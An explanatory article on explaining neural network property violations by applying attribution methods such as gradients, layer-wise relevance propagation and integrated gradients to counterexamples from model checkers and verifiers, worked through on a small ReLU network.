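# Explaining why a neural network violates a property: combining attribution methods with model checking

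## What a model checker reports about a neural network, and what it leaves unexplained

Neural network verification tries to prove or refute statements about how a trained network behaves on every input the statement covers. For an image classifier, those inputs may be every picture within some small distance of one photograph. Testing covers only the inputs somebody thought to try, so it can miss failures where few testers would look. For example, *When to Trust AI* (Kwiatkowska and Zhang, 2023) shows a dashboard photograph of a red traffic light that a network classifies as green after a single pixel turns green.

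When a statement is false, the checking program returns a counterexample, a concrete input on which the network breaks the statement. This is much more useful than a bare "no" because an engineer can run the network on that input and watch it fail. But the counterexample doesn't explain why the network fails. For a photograph, it is a list of many thousands of numbers, most of which may have nothing to do with the failure. A separate line of research, explainable AI, has produced attribution methods, which score how much each part of an input contributed to an output. An obvious idea is to combine the two, using the checker to find the failure and the attribution method to identify what caused it.

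### A network, a property and two counterexamples

A neural network is a function that turns n input numbers into m output numbers through a series of layers. Each neuron multiplies the previous layer's outputs by fixed weights, adds up the products and a constant called the bias, and applies an activation function to the total. In symbols, layer i computes W·z + b, where z is the vector of outputs from layer i − 1, W holds the weights and b the biases, and then applies the activation function to each entry. The most common activation function is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z). A ReLU neuron is on when its total is positive, and it then outputs that total unchanged. Otherwise it is off and outputs zero.

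An input's activation pattern records which neurons are on and which are off. The network reduces to an ordinary linear formula for all inputs that share a pattern, and verifiers rely heavily on this fact.

The following network, small enough to work out by hand, is the running example. It has three inputs x1, x2 and x3, each between 0 and 1, two hidden neurons and one output:

h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1)

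h2 = ReLU(x3 − x1)

y = 2·h1 + h2

The network was not trained. Its weights are such that x1 has opposite effects on the two neurons, which makes it hard to say what x1 contributed.

A property is a precise statement that the outputs must satisfy for all allowed inputs. Kwiatkowska and Zhang split it into a precondition, which defines the allowed inputs, and a postcondition, which their outputs must satisfy. In the example, the precondition is that x1, x2 and x3 all lie in [0, 1], and the postcondition is y ≤ 1. A single allowed input with y above 1 violates the property.

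It helps to express the postcondition as a single number. *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (Zhang, Bandara and colleagues, 2025) does this with a function of the outputs that must be positive for the property to hold. The opposite sign is more convenient for explaining failures, so we define the violation margin as a number computed from the outputs that is positive exactly when the property is violated. Here it is y − 1.

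Adversarial robustness is the most widely studied property, according to *FAME* (2026), a paper on provable explanations of predictions. For an image of a handwritten "7", for example, the network's score for "7" must stay above its scores for the other digits however someone alters the image within a fixed radius. In *Model checking deep neural networks*, a review of the field, Zohra Sbai (2025) sorts properties into robustness, safety and consistency (similar inputs should give similar outputs). These classes overlap somewhat, since she also calls safety "pointwise robustness". The limit y ≤ 1 is a safety property in the plainer sense that some outputs must never occur.

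The example network violates the property on counterexample A = (1, 1, 0.5). The first neuron receives 1 + 1 − 1 = 1 and passes on 1. The second receives 0.5 − 1 = −0.5, so it is off and passes on 0. The output is 2 × 1 + 0 = 2, which exceeds the limit of 1 by a violation margin of 1.

For counterexample B = (0.5, 1, 1), the first neuron receives 0.5 + 1 − 1 = 0.5 and the second receives 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, so both are on. The output is 2 × 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.5, and the margin is 0.5.

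With two hidden neurons there are four activation patterns, so a complete analysis fits in a small table.

| h1 | h2 | Output y | Where y exceeds 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| off | off | 0 | nowhere |
| off | on | x3 − x1 | nowhere |
| on | off | 2·x1 + 2·x2 − 2 | where x1 + x2 > 1.5 (A lies here) |
| on | on | x1 + 2·x2 + x3 − 2 | where x1 + 2·x2 + x3 > 3 (B lies here) |

Each additional neuron can double the number of rows. For networks of practical size, the table is too large to write out in full, so a program has to search it selectively.

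### Model checking in the strict sense

Model checking began with systems that run over time, such as hardware, security protocols and distributed software. The engineer supplies a transition system, which is a set of states and the permitted steps from one to another. A run is a sequence of these steps. The property is a formula in a temporal logic, which adds operators like G ("always"), F ("eventually"), X ("next") and U ("until") to ordinary logic. Sbai gives the example G ¬(output = dangerous), which means that the output is not dangerous at any point in any run.

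Suppose the states of a lift record whether the cabin is moving and whether the door is open, and the property is that the cabin never moves with the door open. If the control logic has a fault that violates this property, the model checker returns a run that shows the violation. In one such run, the cabin is standing still with the door closed, a passenger calls it, it starts to move, and the door opens while it is moving. An engineer who reads this run already has most of an explanation, because a person gave each state its meaning.

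The search can take several forms. An explicit model checker builds one automaton for the system and another for the negation of the property, then looks for a run that both accept. Any such run is a counterexample, and if none exists, the property holds. Symbolic model checkers use compact data structures to handle large groups of states at once. Bounded model checking follows runs only up to some number of steps k. It encodes "a run of at most k steps breaks the property" as a formula and gives it to an SMT solver, a program that looks for values that make a formula of logic and arithmetic true. Any values the solver finds are a counterexample. If there are none, the checker raises k and tries again, up to a preset limit. State explosion is a problem for all these methods, since the number of states can grow exponentially with the size of the system.

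A feedforward network computes an output from an input and then stops, so it has no states in the model checker's sense. Using a model checker therefore requires building a transition system from the network first. Sbai's review tabulates twelve attempts, which differ so much in their models, logics and datasets that she calls the diversity a hindrance to progress.

The way a network is modeled determines what a counterexample contains, and so what it can help explain. FANNet+, a tool by Naseer and colleagues, turns the network into a Kripke structure, which is a transition system with labeled states. Sbai reports that this structure has 1 + nC states for n possible input disturbances and C output classes, and that it omits the hidden neurons. A counterexample from such a model can therefore identify a disturbance and a wrong class, but not a neuron.

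Sena and colleagues treat the network as a program. They write the precondition as an assumption and the postcondition as an assertion, and ESBMC, a bounded model checker for programs, searches for an execution that breaks the assertion. This execution includes every neuron's computation, which could help explain the violation, but it doesn't separate the relevant computations from the rest.

Khmelnitsky and colleagues take a third approach for recurrent networks, which read sequences. They learn a finite automaton from the network's responses to queries, check the automaton, and use counterexamples to correct it where it differs from the network. The automaton describes the network's input-output behaviour and, again, does not represent individual neurons.

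A transition system arises naturally in one setting, when a network acts repeatedly in an environment, for instance by steering a vehicle. The states are those of the environment, and the network chooses among the transitions.

### How a neural network verifier searches

Sbai concedes that model checkers are not used much on neural networks. Most researchers instead use a neural network verifier, a program that solves constraints, computes bounds, or does both to decide whether a property of inputs and outputs holds.

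*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) extends the simplex method, the standard algorithm for systems of linear constraints, to handle ReLU. As *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) explains, each neuron gets two variables, one for the incoming sum and one for the outgoing value, and the second should equal the maximum of 0 and the first. The solver lets the two disagree temporarily and repairs the disagreements as it goes. It splits the problem only if these repairs fail, into one case with the neuron on and one with it off. Katz and colleagues tested the method on networks from ACAS Xu, a prototype aircraft collision-avoidance system, and it scaled to networks about ten times larger than earlier techniques could analyse.

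The other route computes bounds. On the running example, the sum entering each hidden neuron lies somewhere between −1 and 1, so either neuron may be on or off. Kwiatkowska and Zhang describe the usual relaxation for such a neuron: replace the bent ReLU curve, from above, by the straight line that joins its two ends. This gives

h1 ≤ (x1 + x2)/2 and h2 ≤ (x3 − x1 + 1)/2,

and substituting both into the output gives

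y ≤ 0.5·x1 + x2 + 0.5·x3 + 0.5.

The right-hand side is largest at (1, 1, 1), where it equals 2.5. This proves that y never exceeds 2.5 and gives the verifier a candidate counterexample, (1, 1, 1).

Running the suspect input (1, 1, 1) through the real network gives y = 2, so it is a real counterexample to the property y ≤ 1. If the property were y ≤ 2.25, this input would not violate it, but the verifier's bound of 2.5 would be too loose to prove it. The verifier would then raise a false alarm, since the property holds because the largest output anywhere in the allowed range is 2.

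Branch and bound resolves such cases. It applies the quick bound first and, if the result is a false alarm, splits the problem on the sign of some neuron's incoming sum and tries again on each part. In the example, splitting on both neurons gives the four rows of the table. In each row, y is linear and the bound is exact. The maxima are 0, 1, 2 and 2, which proves y ≤ 2.25.

Zhang and colleagues work through a slightly larger case, a network with two hidden layers whose output O must satisfy O + 2.5 ≥ 0 for two inputs in [0, 1]. The first bound is −2.1. A negative bound leaves the property unproved, and the counterexample found here is spurious. They split once, and both halves also give spurious counterexamples. The next split produces four quarters. Two have bounds of 0.4 and count as proved, and a third, at −0.3, gives another spurious counterexample. The fourth, at −1.4, has a real counterexample,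 so the search stops.

A verifier is sound if the property holds whenever the verifier reports that it does. It is complete if it never answers "unknown" and the property fails whenever it reports a violation. Bound propagation on its own is sound but incomplete. Only a real violation can be explained, so anyone who gets a candidate counterexample from a relaxed bound has to run it through the network first to check that it violates the property.

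α,β-CROWN and Marabou, two of the leading tools, use branch and bound. *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (2026) describes α,β-CROWN as the state of the art and notes that verifiers in its family compute provable bounds on the value of every neuron, which a user can extract. A user can therefore learn more about the inside of the network from these verifiers than the verdict alone provides.

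The field is also better organised than the model-checking literature that Sbai surveys. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) describe a contest whose organisers run all tools on the same hardware, with networks in the standard ONNX format and properties in the standard VNNLIB format. Sbai lists the lack of a common specification language among the main difficulties of model checking for networks, but the verifier community has one for conditions on inputs and outputs.

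Neural network verifiers and model checkers both take a claim about all cases and return either a proof or a case that breaks it. The term "model checking" is used loosely, and Kwiatkowska and Zhang treat it as another name for automated verification in general. In the strict sense, a model checker needs a transition system and a temporal formula, and the verifier α,β-CROWN has neither. The two overlap in bounded model checking, which can unroll a feedforward network as a program and pass it to an SMT solver, which then answers the same question as Reluplex. For a network that makes a single decision, a verifier and a model checker return much the same counterexample, an input and the bad output it leads to.

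### The missing reason

For the running example, the program would report (1, 1, 0.5) with y = 2, or (0.5, 1, 1) with y = 1.5. It would not identify which inputs, neurons and activation paths (chains of active neurons from the inputs to the output) produced these values.

In A the second neuron is off, so the whole output comes through the first, and x3 could take any value in its range without changing y. It is less clear how to divide the credit between x1 and x2, because setting either to 0 turns the first neuron off, which makes each look responsible for the whole output. In B both neurons are on and contribute 1 and 0.5 to the output. Increasing x1 slightly raises the first neuron and lowers the second, adding two units to y through the first for every unit it removes through the second. Whether x1 = 0.5 "caused" the violation depends on what it is compared with.

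Attribution methods are attempts to answer such questions with numbers. The simplest uses the gradient, the rate at which the output changes when one input changes slightly. Integrated gradients starts from a baseline input, such as an all-black image, and adds up these rates along the straight line to the actual input. It then multiplies the total for each input value by the difference between that value and its baseline. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) passes the output's value back through the layers, dividing each neuron's share among the neurons that feed into it. LIME perturbs the input many times, records the outputs, and fits a simple model that approximates the network near that input. Shapley values, which come from cooperative game theory, average the difference an input makes over all the orders in which the inputs could be added. Kwiatkowska and Zhang class gradient methods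 and LIME as heuristics that can lack robustness, and contrast them with methods that prove that certain inputs are enough to imply a decision.

### Sbai's proposal, and the source behind it

Sbai's list of open challenges includes a few paragraphs on interpretability, where she proposes combining the two lines of work. Her proposal has three parts.

The first concerns building LRP into a model-checking tool, where it would assign relevance scores to individual neurons and so show their role in a violation that the checker has found. Comparing the scores across different inputs might then reveal which characteristics prevent violations. LRP suits this purpose because it works backwards through every layer and has to compute neuron scores on its way to the inputs. Sbai does not specify which quantity LRP should distribute, and anyone building the tool would have to decide this early. In counterexample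 A, LRP applied to the output would distribute 2, but the output exceeds the limit by only 1.

Sbai gives LIME the second role, which is to explain why a particular violation occurred and to trace the routes that led to it, with emphasis on the neurons or activations involved. Explaining the violation is a reasonable use of LIME, but tracing routes through neurons fits the method badly because LIME is model-agnostic. It uses only inputs and outputs to build a simple model of how the input features affect the prediction, and does not examine hidden neurons. One could feed it hidden activations in place of inputs, but that would be a different design, which Sbai does not describe.

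The third part is what she calls explainable model checking (XMC), in which tools combine formal verification with interpretability techniques to explain violations concisely. She suggests that in a self-driving car, such a tool could identify the sensor readings behind a safety lapse and propose others that would have avoided it. A plain counterexample is already a set of sensor readings, so the tool would be useful only if it picked out the few that matter. For a language model, she suggests that analyzing attention could highlight the words behind a failure, after which developers might retrain the model on more varied examples.

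Sbai reports no experiments on these pairings and gives no algorithms for them. She presents the integration as a direction for research that "may be promising". None of the twelve approaches in her table pairs a model checker with LRP or LIME. The closest work she describes is BDD4BNN, a tool for exact analysis of binarized networks, a restricted kind whose values are all +1 or −1. Its developers used it, without attribution scores, to study what the inputs assigned to a class have in common and why the network misclassifies some of them.

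She does cite a source for XMC, Abeywickrama and Ramchurn's *Engineering Responsible and Explainable Models in Human-Agent Collectives* (2023), but the paper uses an existing model checker for multi-agent systems, MCMAS. It examines how teams of drones and human commanders should behave in disaster response when every available choice may do harm. The model has 11 agents and 31 formulae, and MCMAS explored about 7 × 10^38 reachable states in 9.5 seconds. This shows that a strict model checker can handle a very large state space when the system suits it.

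The explanations come in two forms. When a formula fails, MCMAS draws the counterexample as a graph of states joined by actions, and the engineer finds the reason in the graph. In one scenario, a failing drone must come down either on its own team's hangar, which is full of critical equipment, or on a public car park. A formula requiring the commander's authorisation for the hangar fails, and the graph shows that the commander refused. The other form is a step-by-step simulation, which lists the actions an agent may and may not take, the reasons, and the ethical principle that applies. The reasons appear because Abeywickrama and Ramchurn wrote them into the model, as a separate state that spells out the agent's judgement.

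Abeywickrama and Ramchurn's work does not include a neural network. They list as a limitation that MCMAS does not currently support the verification of machine learning models, though they mention early tools by others for verifying neural networks. They also acknowledge that the engineer judges by eye whether the model has resolved a dilemma correctly, that they have no strong metric for this, and that the explanations are not yet in natural language.

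So the citation supports a narrower claim than the one Sbai uses it to support. A counterexample trace can explain a failure to an engineer when people have written the model and named its states, as with the lift and the drones, but a trained network has no such names. A person can still follow the trace for counterexample A, which is h1 = 1, h2 = 0, y = 2. In a network with a million neurons, the trace would be a million unlabelled numbers, and the MCMAS method does not sort them.

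## Getting a violation worth explaining

An attribution method produces scores for any input, including one on which the deployed network behaves correctly. Before explaining a violation, users therefore need to write the property so that it has a violation margin, choose an encoding of the network, run the checker, and replay the counterexample on the deployed network. They also need to decide which counterexample to explain, because a network that violates a property usually does so on many inputs.

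### From a property to a margin

For the limit y ≤ 1 in the running example, the margin is y − 1. Defining a margin for a classifier takes slightly more work because robustness compares several outputs. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, add a layer that subtracts each class's score from the correct class's score. The property then requires every difference to be at least zero. Reversing the signs and taking the largest result over the other classes gives a violation margin, which is the highest score among those classes minus the correct class's score.

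Suppose a network gives a handwritten "7" a score of 4.1 for "7" and 4.6 for "1", the highest-scoring wrong class. An explanation of this 0.5 margin has to show why "1" scored higher than "7", which is a different question from why "1" scored 4.6.

If a property has several conditions that must all hold, its margin is the largest of their separate margins. If any one condition is enough, it is the smallest. Ladner and colleagues explain that the competition specifications verifiers read define the counterexample rather than the property. Robustness therefore becomes a list of alternatives in which some other class wins, and a tool proves the property by showing that no allowed input fits any of them. Agate, a 2026 entrant that David Shriver built for verification, merges the network and this specification into a single model. Such a model would also suit attribution, since the quantity to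 explain would be an ordinary output.

### Encoding the network, and the ESBMC route

Neural network verifiers encode the network as constraints over real numbers. A finite-state model needs a finite set of inputs, so the modeller has to choose how finely to divide the input space. If the network acts over time, the model can also include probabilities. The third option is to check the program that computes the network.

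ESBMC, the bounded model checker for programs, takes this last route. An early version for GPU code appeared in *Incremental Bounded Model Checking of Artificial Neural Networks in CUDA* (2019). In *Verifying Quantized Neural Networks using SMT-Based Model Checking* (2021), Sena, Song and colleagues start from C code. They replace each input with a placeholder that can take any value, then use assumptions in the code to limit it to the allowed range.

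Curved activation functions are hard for the solver, so Sena and colleagues replace them with lookup tables. A table for the S-shaped sigmoid function needs 1,001 entries between −20 and 20 to stay within 0.01 of the true value. A separate program, Frama-C, computes the range of each intermediate variable and adds it as a further assumption. ESBMC then rewrites the code so that each variable receives a value only once, and passes the resulting formula to an SMT solver.

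One of their networks recognizes vowels in 5 × 5 pixel images. They let every pixel of an ideal "A" vary by up to 80 grey levels and asserted that "A" must keep the highest score. ESBMC returned an image in that range for which "A" does not score highest. A verifier could have returned a similar image, but ESBMC searches the network in the number format the device will use.

The evidence on how far this route scales is mixed. Sena and colleagues proved one property for all 45 ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks, while the verifier Marabou timed out on 13. The property held every time, so this comparison did not test the search for counterexamples. Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025), in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, later ran eight software verifiers, including ESBMC, on 912 pieces of network code with known answers. On average the tools were right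 on 11% and wrong on 3%, and they could not reliably check more than one layer at a time. These tests used the tools' standard competition settings, without the earlier paper's tailored preparation, which may account for part of the gap. Still, a 3% rate of wrong verdicts is high when only 11% are right, which is a good reason to replay a counterexample before trusting it.

### False counterexamples and how to catch them

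A counterexample can be spurious because the checker searched an over-approximation, a simplified model that allows more behaviour than the network has. The relaxed bound in the running example allowed such extra behaviour. *Model checking deep neural networks* lists counterexample-guided abstraction refinement among the techniques that suit networks. In this method, the checker starts with a coarse model and uses each spurious counterexample to refine it, until the checker either proves the property or finds a real violation.

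Lookup tables can cause the same trouble, even though they replace the function with a slightly different one rather than a looser one. Sena and colleagues compared tables with one and two decimal places on 156 checks. In one check, the coarser table gave a counterexample that disappeared with the finer table. They then used MATLAB to run every counterexample from the finer table through versions of the networks without tables, and all were valid.

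The other cause is that verifiers mostly reason about real numbers, while computers round after every operation. Sena and colleagues illustrate this with a network that computes ReLU(2·x1 − 3·x2) + ReLU(x1 + 4·x2) and must output at least 2.7. At (0.749, 0.498) the exact output is 2.745, which is high enough. With only six binary digits after the point, the output drops to about 2.69 and violates the property. In their vowel tests, one robustness property for "A" held in every format from 7 to 13 bits. At 14 bits and above, ESBMC either found a counterexample or timed out.

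Rounding also makes the order of operations matter. Szász and colleagues give the example of 2^53 + 1 − 2^53, which in double precision can come out as 0 if computed from left to right, but as 1 if the subtraction is done first. Parallel hardware may change the order from one run to the next. Szász and colleagues used this dependence on order to build networks that are harmless in exact arithmetic but misclassify inputs in a chosen deployment environment, and every verifier they tested missed the fault.

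A network may violate a property in real arithmetic but not on the device, or on the device but not in real arithmetic. Manino and colleagues show the second case with SoftSign, the activation function x/(|x| + 1). Mathematically, it never decreases as x grows, but in 32-bit code it gives 0.9375 for 15 and 0.93749994 for an input about three millionths larger.

Replay catches both kinds of false counterexample, provided that it uses the deployed network. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) reports that the same counterexample could give different outputs on different hardware. The competition's organisers therefore published two sets of results, one that judged replays strictly and one that allowed a tolerance of 10^-6.

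For 2026, Ladner and colleagues stopped allowing any tolerance on the input. With a tolerance, one tool could prove a property while another returned an input just outside the permitted range, and both would count as correct. The input must now satisfy the precondition exactly, and the organisers compute the output with a fixed version of ONNX Runtime. If the output falls short of a violation by at most 10^-4, the tool still gets its points, but the result cannot overturn another tool's proof. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that results very close to the boundary may still depend on the details of the computation.

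The violation margin helps identify violations that may be due to rounding. A and B have margins of 1 and 0.5, far too large for rounding to matter. The input (0.75, 0.75, 0.5) gives y = 1 exactly, so a tiny rounding error could turn it into a violation. An explanation in terms of x1 and x2 would then leave out the rounding error that pushed y past 1.

### Which counterexample to explain

By default, an engineer explains the first counterexample the tool finds, which depends on the solver and the number format. Sena and colleagues note that the four SMT solvers ESBMC can use generally return different counterexamples. At 8 bits, the altered vowel images differ visibly from the originals, while at 32 bits the changes are faint and cover the whole image. An attribution method would probably produce quite different explanations for the two.

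Many verifiers look for an easy counterexample, often by sampling, before attempting a proof. In the running example, about 15% of the allowed inputs violate the property. Of these, five sevenths have the same activation pattern as A, with only the first neuron on, and two sevenths have the same pattern as B, with both on. An engineer who samples at random and explains the first violation found will therefore usually conclude that the second neuron contributes nothing. That is correct for A, but B would not violate the property without the second neuron.

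Another option is to take the counterexample nearest to an input that the network handles correctly. Starting from (0.5, 0.5, 0.5), where y = 0, violations appear only when each input may move by more than 0.25. One just past that distance is (0.76, 0.76, 0.5), where y = 1.04. A nearby counterexample contains few irrelevant changes, which makes it easier to explain. But it also violates the property by only a small margin, here 0.04, and the nearest violations are generally the most exposed to rounding.

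The engineer can also collect many counterexamples. NNV, a verifier from Vanderbilt University, can construct and draw the complete set of violating inputs when its exact analysis is feasible. In the running example, this set is the two violating rows of the activation pattern table. For larger networks, it is more realistic to list only some of the counterexamples.

### Explaining an error by the closest correct run

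Software engineers had to explain counterexamples long before anyone applied model checkers to neural networks. In *Error Explanation with Distance Metrics* (2006), Groce, Chaki and colleagues compare a failing run of a program with the most similar successful run. They base this on the philosopher David Lewis's account of causation, in which an effect depends on a cause if the effect is absent from the most similar situations without the cause.

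The tool explain extends CBMC, a bounded model checker for C programs. CBMC builds a formula whose solutions are failing runs and solves it to get one. explain then builds a second formula whose solutions are successful runs, and uses a solver to find the one that differs from the failing run in the fewest variables. It shows the user only the differences that are relevant to the error.

One example is a short program that should find the smallest and largest of three numbers. By mistake, line 10 overwrites the largest value instead of the smallest. With inputs 1, 0 and 1, the program ends with a "smallest" value of 1 and a "largest" of 0. The closest successful run has inputs 1, 1 and 1. It differs in five values, including the condition on line 9 that decides whether line 10 runs, so the comparison leads the programmer to the fault.

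Counterexample A produces a tie, because lowering x1 from 1 to 0.5 brings y down to 1, and so does lowering x2 to 0.5. Groce and colleagues warn that many successful runs may be equally close, in which case their tool picks one arbitrarily and the user may have to add assumptions to get a more helpful one. On B, the result depends on the distance measure.

| What to minimise | Closest correct input to B = (0.5, 1, 1) | Inputs that differ |
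|---|---|---|
| Number of inputs changed | (0, 1, 1), (0.5, 0.75, 1) or (0.5, 1, 0.5), among others | any one of the three |
| Total change | (0.5, 0.75, 1) | x2 |
| Largest change to any input | (0.375, 0.875, 0.875) | all three |

All of these inputs give y = 1, but they suggest different explanations, and nothing in the property favours one over another.

Changing one input of a program may leave most variables as they were, but changing one input of a neural network slightly alters almost every later neuron, so a list of differing variables would include most of the network. *Explaining Abstract Counterexamples*, by Chaki, Groce and Strichman, extends the method to abstract runs, where the differences concern conditions on variables instead of exact values. For a ReLU network, the obvious condition is whether a neuron is on, but comparing only that would miss the problem in A. A and its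 closest correct inputs have the same activation pattern, with the first neuron on and the second off, but the first neuron's output is too high in A.

*Data Mining-Based Techniques for Software Fault Localization* (2025) notes that comparison with a single correct run can fail when the faulty statement runs in both the failing and the passing execution. This is the normal case in a feedforward network, because every neuron's computation runs every time. Some software tools compare more runs. According to *Automata Models for Effective Bug Pattern Description* (2025), the model checkers SLAM and Java PathFinder gather several versions of an error and similar runs that succeed, then extract the key elements from them.

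### FANNet: reading causes from many counterexamples

Naseer, Minhas and colleagues (2019), in *FANNet*, collected many counterexamples from a neural network and tried to read the reasons for its failures from them. This seems to be the earliest worked case of using a model checker on a network in this way. (FANNet+ is a later, faster version.)

Naseer and colleagues first translate the trained weights and activations into the input language of nuXmv, a symbolic model checker, and confirm that the model gives the right labels without noise. They then set a wide noise range. nuXmv non-deterministically picks any noise vector in the range, and the model adds the noise to the input as a percentage of each value. If the label can change, nuXmv returns a counterexample, and they narrow the range and try again. The range at which no counterexample remains is the noise tolerance for that input.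 They repeat this for every test input. They also add a property that excludes noise vectors already found, so each new counterexample gives a different one.

The test case was a network that uses gene measurements to distinguish two types of leukaemia. It has 6 input nodes, 20 hidden neurons and 2 outputs. It correctly classified all 38 training samples and 32 of the 34 test samples (94.12%).

For these correctly classified samples, noise of up to ±11% never changed the label. Naseer and colleagues call this an estimate because they considered only whole percentages, so the proof doesn't cover noise of 10.5%, for example. With noise on all six nodes, there are still 23^6, or about 148 million, combinations for each sample, which nuXmv covers without trying each one. The tolerance reflects the weakest samples. A few near the boundary between the classes were very sensitive, while others kept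 their label even with 50% noise.

Naseer and colleagues also used the counterexamples to draw conclusions about the inputs and training bias. No counterexample had positive noise at node i5, and more had positive than negative noise at node i2. The researchers suggested that designers could use such findings to decide which measurements need the most precision. Samples from one class, L0, were more likely to change label than those from the other, L1, which made up about 70% of the training samples. The researchers took this as confirmation that the training data had biased the network.

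### What a count of counterexamples can show

The noise tolerance is based on a search of every case in the model, but the other two findings are based only on the counterexamples that nuXmv happened to return. Naseer and colleagues say that they did not aim to search for counterexamples exhaustively. The counterexamples are not a random sample, so their proportions may reflect the solver's search order. The absence of positive noise at i5 is suggestive, and they could have tested it by allowing only positive noise at that node and checking with nuXmv whether any violation remained. Because the noise is a percentage of each input, an input close to zero receives almost none and will look insensitive whatever its weight.

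The case for training bias is weaker. The imbalance in the errors matches the imbalance in the data, but the evidence comes from one network and one dataset. The L0 samples might lie closer to the decision boundary for biological reasons. Retraining on equal numbers from each class would be a fairer test. The formal definition in *FANNet* doesn't help much, since almost any network would satisfy it. It requires only that some noise changes the label of one input and not of another.

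Even counting how often each input is high across all violations can be misleading about which inputs matter. In the running example, x2 is above 0.5 in every violation, x1 in 93% and x3 in 57%. An input with no effect would be above 0.5 about 50% of the time, so x3 looks almost irrelevant, yet lowering it from 1 to 0.5 in B removes the violation. Counting each activation pattern separately doesn't solve the problem. In the row for A's pattern, the formula for y does not include x3, but x3 exceeds 0.5 in only 40% of the violations with that pattern, which wrongly suggests that low values help cause them. Its values tend to be low because the second neuron is off only when x3 is no greater than x1.

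## Scoring the inputs of a counterexample

Most attribution tools explain a prediction, so by default they score each input's contribution to the class the network chose. To explain a violation, an engineer should apply them to the violation margin instead, because its sign determines whether the property fails.

The handwritten "7" that scores 4.6 for "1" and 4.1 for "7" illustrates the difference. Suppose that only two pixels, p and q, affect these scores, that both have the value 1, and that

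score for "1" = 4p + 0.6q

score for "7" = 4p + 0.1q.

The score for "1" exceeds the score for "7" by 0.5q, so only q can explain why "1" overtook "7". The input p raises both scores by the same amount, but an explanation of the winning score alone still attributes 4 of its 4.6 points to p.

The engineer can get the margin as an output by reusing the subtraction layer that Szász and colleagues add for verification. With many classes, the margin is the largest of several differences, and which class produces it may change with the input. It is simpler to choose the class that produces the largest difference at the counterexample and explain only that difference.

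For a fixed limit such as y ≤ 1, the margin is the output minus a constant, so most methods give the inputs the same scores whether they explain the margin or the output. They would not work on the verdict alone ("violated" or "not violated"). Every allowed input close to A violates the property, so a method that measures how small changes affect the verdict would score all three inputs zero.

### Gradients and layer-wise relevance propagation

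The gradient method scores input j by the slope ∂m/∂x_j, where m is the margin. One backward pass computes the slopes for all inputs. At A only the first neuron is on and y = 2·x1 + 2·x2 − 2, so the scores are (2, 2, 0). At B both neurons are on and the scores are (1, 2, 1).

In a ReLU network, these slopes stay exact while the activation pattern stays the same. Dividing the margin by a slope then gives how far that input alone must fall to remove the violation. At B, where the margin is 0.5, x1 must fall by 0.5, x2 by 0.25, or x3 by 0.5. These decreases give the three correct inputs listed earlier as the closest to B when only one input may change.

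The gradient is less useful where the output has levelled off. For example, suppose a network has one input x between 0 and 1, the output 2 − 2·ReLU(1 − 4x) and the same limit of 1. At x = 1 the output is 2, which violates the property, but the slope is 0, so x gets a score of 0. Yet x is the only input, and lowering it to 0 reduces the output to 0.

The basic rule by which LRP passes shares of the output, known as relevance, back through the layers is

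R_j = Σ_k (a_j · w_jk / z_k) · R_k

where R_k is the relevance of neuron k, a_j is the value of the neuron or input j that feeds into it, w_jk is the weight between them, and z_k is the total entering neuron k, including its bias. Each input gets relevance in proportion to its part of the total, and the bias takes a part too.

Suppose LRP starts from the output at A, y = 2. All of this relevance goes to the first neuron, where the incoming total is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1. The inputs x1 and x2 each contribute 1 to this total and so receive 2 each, while the bias contributes −1 and receives −2. The input scores are (2, 2, 0), and together with the bias they add up to 2. At B the same procedure gives input scores of (0.5, 2, 1), again with −2 for the bias.

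These input scores stay the same if LRP starts from the margin of 1, because the limit acts as an extra bias of −1 at the output. Other versions of LRP leave out the biases and divide the relevance among the inputs only. At A, they give (1, 1, 0) when they start from the output and (0.5, 0.5, 0) when they start from the margin, so the user has to state whether the scores divide the output or the margin.

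In a ReLU network, the basic rule is equivalent to multiplying each input's slope by its value, so an input of 0 always scores 0. This is a drawback when a missing sensor reading causes the violation. The rule's advantage for explaining a violation is still that it also scores neurons. At A, the first neuron scores 2 and the second scores 0.

### Integrated gradients and the choice of baseline

Integrated gradients compares the counterexample x with a baseline b:

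score_j = (x_j − b_j) · ∫₀¹ ∂m/∂x_j (b + α·(x − b)) dα

Here α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the counterexample, so the integral is the average slope along the straight line between them. The scores add up to m(x) − m(b), which is called completeness. If the baseline satisfies the property, the scores account for the whole change from a safe output to an unsafe one. The method also works on the levelled-off network above, where the baseline x = 0 gives x a score of 2.

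With the baseline (0, 0, 0), where y = 0, the first neuron switches on halfway along the path to A, so the slopes for x1 and x2 are 0 for the first half and 2 for the second. The scores are (1, 1, 0), an equal split between x1 and x2. But y is also 0 at (1, 0, 0.5), which differs from A only in x2, and from that baseline the scores are (0, 2, 0). From (0, 1, 0), where y is again 0, they are (2, 0, 0). Nothing in the property makes one of these baselines better than the others, yet x1 gets half the credit with the first, none with the second and all of it with the third.

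At B, even the sign of a score can mislead. On the path from (0, 0, 0), the second neuron is on from the start, but the first is on only for the last third. The average slope for x1 is therefore 2/3 − 1 = −1/3. Since x1 rises by 0.5 along the path, it scores −1/6, and the full result is (−1/6, 2/3, 1). With x2 and x3 at their values in B, the output is 1 + x1, so setting x1 to 0 restores the property, although the negative score suggests that x1 works against the violation. The score is negative because the average includes inputs far from B, where the first neuron is off and raising x1 lowers the output.

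Other baselines that satisfy the property produce different scores. With the baseline (0.5, 0.5, 0.5), x1 scores 0 because it has the same value in the baseline as in B. With (0, 1, 1), where y is exactly 1, x1 scores 0.5, which is the entire violation margin.

For robustness properties, the natural baseline is the original image, which the network classifies correctly and which was altered to produce the counterexample. With this baseline, unaltered pixels score 0, and the altered pixels' scores show how the alteration turned a negative margin into a positive one. Some unaltered pixels may still matter despite scoring 0, as x1 does at B when the baseline is (0.5, 0.5, 0.5). For other properties, a nearby input that the network handles correctly is a reasonable baseline, though there may be several. The conventional all-black image is riskier because it may violate the property, and the path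 from it to the counterexample may pass through inputs unlike any the network will receive in use. An engineer who reports integrated gradients should state the baseline and check whether the ranking of inputs stays the same with another baseline that satisfies the property.

### LIME and Shapley values

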